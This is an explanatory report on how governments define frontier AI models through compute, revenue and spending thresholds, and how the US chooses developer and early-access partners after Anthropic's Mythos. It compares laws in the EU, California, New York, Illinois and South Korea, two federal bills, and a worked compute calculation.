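# How governments define frontier AI models and choose trusted partners among developers

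## What a frontier model is and why governments choose partners

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that put extra duties on the companies that build such models, and the US federal government has arranged to examine some of these models before their public release. A government that wants to do either must decide which models count and which companies to work with. Some of these decisions are in published statutes, but others, particularly in the United States since June 2026, are in classified or unpublished documents.

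### Models, training and weights

People can use one general-purpose model for many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing software and looking for mistakes in programs, whereas a spam filter can only sort mail. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models as of mid-May 2026. Five belonged to American companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3. The other two were DeepSeek V4, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Mistral Large 3, by the French company Mistral. Such lists go out of date quickly, and they depend on whether one counts models that the public cannot use. Sexton left out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five weeks earlier and kept from general release.

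A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's predictions. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the developer runs the model to answer users' requests, a stage called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

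Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Sexton compares training compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. It measures the work that went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Performance also depends on the compute used at inference, when the trained model is run. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model kept getting further through simulated cyber-attacks as testers let it use more tokens (short chunks of text), up to their limit of 100 million, even though its training compute stayed the same.

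Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send in requests, so the developer can refuse a customer, watch for abuse or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and can't take them back afterward. Companies have disagreed for years about whether to release weights. According to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, as of 2023 Meta had opened some of its most advanced models, while most other leading companies were more reluctant and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. Supporters of openness answered that it makes developers more accountable and lets many more people look for safety problems. Governments can control who gets a model early only while its weights stay closed.

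### From a relative term to a legal test

In US policy, "frontier" began as a comparison with existing models. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their promises included having people attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, publishing reports on what the models could do, and guarding unreleased weights against theft. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, with DALL-E 2 for images. A law firm's client note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), concluded that the commitments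 covered only the next generation of models, not those already on the market.

This definition is hard to apply. If a new model beats GPT-4 at programming but loses to it at translation, the text gives no way to decide whether it is "overall" more powerful. If two companies release equally capable models a month apart, and the first goes beyond the frontier, the second only matches it. Read literally, the commitments would not cover the later model, even though it carries the same risks. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release, and nobody is assigned to decide. These problems probably didn't matter much at the time, since the seven companies had volunteered and intended the commitments to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force.

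A law needs a more precise definition than this. A developer has to be able to work out whether the duties apply, preferably before it has spent the money on training, and a regulator or court has to be able to reach the same answer from evidence. Training compute suits this fairly well because a developer can estimate it in advance and count it afterwards. Sexton calls it the most common legal yardstick and "a workable proxy", and the EU, California and New York all use numerical compute thresholds. But Sexton also wants lawmakers to move towards definitions that they can update and that include capability, because more and more models will pass any fixed compute threshold. Capability is harder to use because somebody has to choose the test, run it and decide what score counts.

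The US federal government has chosen to define frontier models by their capabilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, here the June order) took effect when President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to set a threshold for "covered frontier models" through a classified process that assesses cyber capabilities. In a social media post that day, the White House said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Whether that remains true depends on where officials set the threshold.

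### Two kinds of partner

Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so a government that wants to examine one before release usually needs the developer's cooperation. This is especially true in the United States, where the June order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. A developer partner is a company that agrees to let the government test its models or to share information with the government. On 5 May 2026, for example, NIST, the US standards agency, announced agreements under which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic also had agreements, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

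Developers have their own reasons to partner with governments. Microsoft tests its own models regularly, but CNN reported that CAISI offers additional technical, scientific and national security expertise. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that people at the leading companies said they were cooperating with the White House, and that the companies also saw partnership as a way to avoid "more draconian steps".

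An early-access partner is an organisation that may use a model before its general release. It need not develop AI itself. For example, a bank might run a new model over its own software to find security holes. Early access is useful because a model that can find holes for defenders can also find them for attackers, and getting it some weeks earlier gives defenders time to fix the holes.

In the June order, "trusted partners" means partners who get early access to a model, not a list of approved AI companies. Developers can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as a trusted partner too. Google and Microsoft are both developers whose models the government tests and partners with early access to another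 developer's model. CAISI tests models from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Google and Microsoft as launch partners in the programme that gave selected organisations early use of Mythos.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, broadly welcomed the order but told O'Brien that it was vague about how officials would decide which models qualify and how they would pick the partners with early access. He feared that the government could use its discretion over models against a developer it was already fighting with, such as Anthropic. With early access, the risk is more that some banks or software companies get a head start over their competitors. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House's fact sheet for the order, says the administration is not in the business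 of "picking winners and losers", which fits poorly with having a role in selecting who gets a model first.

Two months later, in August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which trusted partners would get early access. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America".

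### The US bodies involved

Several agencies share the work. The roles below come mainly from the June order and NIST's descriptions of CAISI.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense | Gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems; its director decides which models are covered frontier models |
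| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal systems and helps operators of critical infrastructure; helps to design the voluntary framework |
| Commerce Department | Cabinet department | Oversees NIST, through which it advises on the framework |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Commerce Department | Develops measurement methods and technical standards; houses CAISI |
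| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST | Signs voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their models |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House | Coordinates national cyber policy; advises on the framework and on which models it covers |

The Treasury also has a leading part, which is less odd than it looks given how worried officials were about banks.

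NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes CAISI as the government's main point of contact for the industry, but the June order gives the NSA the decision on covered models. CAISI is also very small. It was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. By then it had a new name, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it had signed its May 2026 agreements as CAISI.

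CSIS analysts criticised the order for giving too much responsibility to the Treasury and the White House chief of staff, and too little to the offices with technical knowledge of cybersecurity. This criticism seems fair for the new clearinghouse on software flaws, which the Treasury leads. It seems less convincing for the designation of models, where the NSA director decides and the chief of staff only advises, through the National Cyber Director.

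### How Mythos led to the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company attributed this to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

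Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It set up this early-access programme on its own, about two months before the June order gave the government a formal role in one.

Anthropic has an interest in how capable Mythos appears, so outside tests carry more weight. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the testers estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude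 Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of the flaw, and judges Mythos a major advance in exploit development.

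Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's Mythos model. By early May, according to Claims Journal (2026), White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had also become more involved, and the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities, so Anthropic's caution alone could no longer contain the problem. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, but the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected.

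The model review in the order Trump signed is voluntary. He had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called it off, worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Bond and Shivaram, 2026) reports that the earlier version allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which the final version cut to 30. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly briefed leading developers before the order's release. On the day Trump signed, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, after what the company called close collaboration with the US government, among others.

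The order doesn't mention Mythos, but CSIS traces it directly to the model, and the timing and narrow focus on cyber capabilities make that hard to doubt. The administration had already promised in July 2025, however, to vet models for national security risks. Insurance Journal (2026) describes the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as fulfilling that pledge, and they also built on earlier partnerships. Without Mythos, the government would probably still have had developer partners, but perhaps no federal process for choosing early-access partners.

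The June order aims to strengthen the cyber defences of government and private computer systems and to protect American AI technology from theft, without heavily regulating developers. For the most cyber-capable models, it seeks to do this through a voluntary arrangement that gives the government, and then selected defenders, access before everyone else.

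## Definitions based on training compute and company size

Before the June order, the US federal government identified powerful models by their training compute. State laws and bills in Congress still do, and nearly all of them set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of that. The texts differ much more on other points that a developer needs to know: which operations to count, whether it can contest the result, and how big a company has to be before the heavier duties apply.

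### The origin of 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 describes dangerous capabilities and adds a numerical threshold as a stopgap. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards against such uses.

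A company can't tell from a model's specifications whether it fits this description, so the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions and itself set temporary ones. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

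Companies that crossed the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the model performed in tests for dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later laws kept its threshold of 10^26. That number did not mark a measured point where danger begins. No model on the market had crossed it when Biden signed the order, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation.

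The order also did not say whether the computing power used to train a model included fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) or reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely). A developer that used 9×10^25 operations on the original run and 2×10^25 on later stages could have argued that its model was below the threshold.

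### California's two tiers, and Illinois's copy

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It defines a model as a frontier model if the total is greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, a developer can't stay under the threshold by having its chips calculate in whole numbers.

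Under SB 53, a frontier model must be a foundation model, which the law defines as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would probably fall outside the law, no matter how much compute its developer used to train it.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

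All revenue of the developer and its affiliates counts, whether or not it comes from AI. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer or shares an owner with it. A small AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain with $2 billion in sales would become a large frontier developer when it began a qualifying training run, even if it had never sold anything. An independent laboratory with $5 billion from investors and $100 million in sales would stay in the lower tier, because investment isn't revenue. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the bill's findings that their models might also become dangerous and require another law.

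The definitions are harder to apply when a company fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model. Suppose the original run took 2×10^26 operations and the second company adds 10^22. The modified model may well count as a frontier model, since the total includes "the original training run" and the text doesn't specify whose. But the second company is probably not a frontier developer, because a developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and 10^22 is far below it. The phrase "intends to use" also means that the law covers a developer from the start of a run, before the count passes 10^26.

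Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same compute threshold of 10^26, the same list of what counts toward it and the same revenue threshold of $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million therefore takes on more obligations in Illinois than in California.

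### New York's abandoned cost test

New York tried a different definition and later abandoned it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, a model qualified if it took more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost of more than $100 million. The act also covered knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A model distilled from a frontier model qualified if its own compute cost was more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations it took.

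The bill defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run only, at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began, as reasonably assessed by the developer. Using market prices prevented a company with its own data centres from reporting a lower internal cost, and it also made coverage depend on the price of chips. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so the model is covered. If chips become twice as fast at the same rent, the same run costs about $69 million and the model is no longer covered.

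The 2025 text also classified companies by spending. It defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that trained a frontier model from scratch always met the spending condition, because a single qualifying model already cost more than that. The condition could, however, exclude companies that only distilled models. A company whose only frontier models were distilled ones costing $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to become a large developer.

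Governor Kathy Hochul had already negotiated changes to this version when she signed it on 19 December 2025, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". As a complaint about the definitions, this is slightly odd, because they were more specific than their replacements.

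The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 article and adopts California's definitions. The law is broader because it now covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. It is narrower because a distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds that threshold, and because a company that has spent $300 million on frontier training and earned $50 million in revenue is no longer in the upper tier. New York kept an exception for academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and share the cost of the office that administers the law.

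### The federal bills

Two bills in Congress use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models, but they classify companies differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, dated 2 June 2026. Like California's law, it has an upper tier for companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. It also sets a minimum for the lower tier, so a company counts as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling anything would therefore have no duties as a frontier developer, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world.

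Seven weeks later Obernolte had a new bill that deals with this problem. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, removes the revenue floor from the lowest tier, so any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. It then has two higher tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test:

| Tier | Gross revenue over the preceding 36 months | AI-related development spending over the same period |
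| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No test | No test |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must pass both tests to enter a tier, and it counts its affiliates' money along with its own. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, and very large developers must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how they manage catastrophic risk.

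The revenue figures look similar to those in the June draft but cover three years. More than $50 million over 36 months averages about $17 million a year, which is low for a developer that can spend $1 billion on AI, so spending will usually decide whether a developer counts as large. The bill also applies its thresholds on the first day of each month, whereas the state laws use the previous full calendar year, so a fast-growing company could become large in April rather than the following January.

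AI-related development spending means money that a company has paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however its accounts treat that money. If a company buys chips for training and spreads the cost over five years in its books, the whole amount still counts when the company incurs it. The definition covers all AI development, so a company's spending on self-driving cars would help to make it a large frontier developer if it also trained a frontier model. The definition doesn't list the cost of running finished models for customers. A company that uses the same data centre for training and for serving customers would have to divide the bill, and the definition gives no method for this. Spending is harder to check from outside than a listed company's revenue, but it seems to measure more directly what makes a developer "well-resourced",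 as SB 53 describes its own upper tier.

The bill misprints its most important number, the compute threshold, as "10✖26". Taken literally, that is 260 operations, which would cover every foundation model ever trained. The sponsors plainly meant 10^26, the figure in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

### The European procedure

The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" instead of "frontier" model. A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute is only one way to qualify. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to qualify, though its developer can try to rebut that presumption, whereas in the United States a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations qualifies as frontier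 automatically.

The EU AI Act's systemic-risk category applies only to general-purpose models. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and generates text, images or video. Models above this lower threshold fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the systemic-risk category adds further duties.

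The developer then calculates the model's cumulative compute. Under the recitals of the EU AI Act, the explanatory passages before its articles, this includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). The American texts don't mention synthetic data. If a developer has a large model write a few trillion words of exercises to train a new one, the new model's total may therefore be higher under the EU Act than under California's law.

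The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. Developers normally plan the size of a training run before it starts, so they may have to notify the Commission during training or even before it begins.

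When the developer notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception. The Center for Data Innovation says this means showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The developer might, for example, have used a lot of compute inefficiently and produced a mediocre model. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the model stays in the category if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient.

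The Commission can also designate a model that is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text and images;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks;
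- its reach, including the number of registered users.

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reach is one of several criteria, so meeting this threshold doesn't lead to automatic designation. However, the criterion means that a small, cheap and very popular model could end up in the category, which can't happen under any of the American texts. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider six months after a designation if it has new reasons. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category.

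A developer's size doesn't affect how its model is classified. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties for the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places its safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute passes a threshold. A presidential decree sets the number, so the government can change it without going back to the National Assembly. The decree uses 10^26 operations and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. In practice, the test is therefore narrower than California's, where compute alone is enough. South Korea's safety duties do not depend on the developer's revenue.

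### Who can move the lines

The European Commission can amend the thresholds in the EU AI Act by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The changes it recommends must also keep the definition at the actual frontier. New York's office can recommend updates in its annual report.

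The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. That requirement conflicts with the ban on lowering thresholds. If better algorithms let someone build a dangerous model with 5×10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would have to cover it but could not lower the compute threshold to do so.

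### A worked example

Developers can estimate the compute of an ordinary training run with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Take a model with 2×10^11 (200 billion) active parameters and 3×10^13 (30 trillion) training tokens:

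6 × (2×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP

"Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had a trillion parameters in total and the developer used that number in the formula, it would get 1.8×10^26 and wrongly conclude that the model had passed the American threshold.

The model's training compute of 3.6×10^25 operations is 3.6 times the European threshold and 36% of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Training passes the European threshold of 10^25 after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through the run. The developer must notify the European Commission, but it doesn't yet have a frontier model under the three states' laws, and the model doesn't meet the South Korean compute test either.

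Now suppose the developer adds 7×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to improve the model's programming ability, bringing the total to 1.06×10^26. California, New York, Illinois and both federal bills count reinforcement learning, so the model is now a frontier model under all five. Under Executive Order 14110, the result would have depended on whether "trained" included reinforcement learning.

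New York's 2025 text would have been even harder to apply. At the same illustrative chip prices as before, the original run costs about $50 million, and the full 1.06×10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, cost about $147 million. The model therefore meets the $100 million threshold only if the "final training run" includes the reinforcement learning.

The total is only 6% above 10^26, so small differences in counting matter even under the current laws. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts and then learns from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from every token it generates, a quarter of the 7×10^25 goes into generation. A developer that left out generation would get 5.25×10^25 for the stage and 8.85×10^25 overall, which is below the threshold. The wording of SB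 53, "computing for" reinforcement learning, suggests that generation counts, since the process can't work without it. But the definition isn't explicit, and a company close to the threshold would have a reason to argue that generation doesn't count.

The company's finances decide what happens next. Here are four imaginary developers of the same 1.06×10^26 model:

| | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | California, New York and Illinois | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act bill |
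| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up | $30 million | $60 million | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer | Not covered | Large |
| Growing laboratory | $300 million | $550 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large |
| Software company | $900 million | $2.4 billion | $700 million | Large | Large | Frontier developer |
| Technology giant | $20 billion | $35 billion | $40 billion | Large | Large | Very large |

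State law puts the heavier duties on the software company, which has many customers but spends comparatively little on AI. The FRONTIER Act would put them on the start-up, which has spent more than twice as much on AI development. Spending seems the better guide to what a developer might build next. Revenue may be a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, though one that spends $1.5 billion on AI probably can. The EU treats all four companies the same because their model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

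### The tests side by side

| Text | Status | Compute line | What the total includes | Company tiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training; later stages not mentioned | None |
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | More than 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Large: more than $500 million revenue in the preceding calendar year |
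| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | More than 10^26 and more than $100 million compute cost; or distilled from such a model at more than $5 million | Operations: training, with no list of stages. Cost: final training run only | Large: more than $100 million total compute cost for frontier models |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Amendments signed March 2026 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California |
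| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | More than 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other substantial modifications | Frontier developer: more than $50 million annual revenue. Large: more than $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | More than 10^26 (misprinted in the bill) | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other substantial modifications | Large: more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
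| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 creates a rebuttable presumption; the Commission can designate models below it | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning | None for classification |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | 10^26, set by decree, with further conditions | Cumulative training compute | None for the safety duties |

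## How well compute and size tests identify the most capable models

A developer can usually work out whether its model is above a compute threshold, but it is harder to tell whether the models above the threshold are the most capable ones. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained some frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the threshold in the American state laws already misses some of the models it was supposed to cover. Critics have mostly worried about the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary models as training runs grew.

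### The projected number of models above 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that, if trends continued, about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations would exist by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first such model in Epoch's dataset was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

Epoch first projects the size of the largest training run in each future year. This depends on what the developer spends on hardware, how much computing each dollar buys and how long the run lasts. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then assumes that the other models will fall below the largest one in roughly the same pattern as in 2010–2024, when a few models each year came close to it and many used far less. Finally, it projects how many notable models developers will release, draws that number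 at random from the distribution and counts the ones above 10^26. The results vary a lot with investment and with how many developers keep up with the leader:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest hardware cluster in 2030 | Models released in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Total above 10^26 by 2027 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
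| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The totals are cumulative, so they include models that will be years old by 2030. If training compute grew 4.6-fold a year, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 2,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025, and most of the 235 models in the median scenario would be far behind the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation argues that their developers would then pay for audits and reports on models that are far from posing a catastrophic risk. It is probably right about many of these models, but a model can still be dangerous when better ones exist.

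Epoch's totals could be too low. Its dataset covers only notable models, such as highly cited models, widely used ones or the best of their time. It also counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. The dataset misses more models further below the frontier. Epoch knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23 operations, but only 156 were notable. By 2030, 10^26 will be far below the frontier too. The projection is also fairly old. Epoch published it in May 2025, but Sexton still relied on it in May 2026, as did the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026.

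The number of developers matters more than the number of models, because the laws put their duties on developers. Rijo cites an Epoch count of 33 models at or above 10^25 operations in June 2025, from only 12 developers. At the same ratio, 235 models would come from about 85 developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", far fewer than 85. But the revenue and spending tiers would spare many of the 85 the heavier duties, so over-inclusion looks like a real but manageable problem, at least for the next few years.

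### Frontier models below 10^26

A compute test can also miss a frontier model, which is more serious. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training. They should therefore be close to what California counts. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows for exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations.

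If one of the smaller Claude models took 6×10^25 operations and was the best model on the market at release, it still wouldn't be a frontier model under SB 53, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish the report that California requires with each new frontier model. If Nesov is right about Mythos, Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer and would still need a framework for managing catastrophic risks. But a rival that matched the smaller Claude model and had never trained anything larger would have no duties under SB 53, even with $20 billion in revenue.

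The size tests can't fix this, because they only sort companies that have already passed the compute test. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. A company could spend $10 billion on AI development over three years and not be covered by the bill if none of its models went above 10^26. The EU, whose threshold is 10^25, would presume that the 6×10^25 model poses systemic risk.

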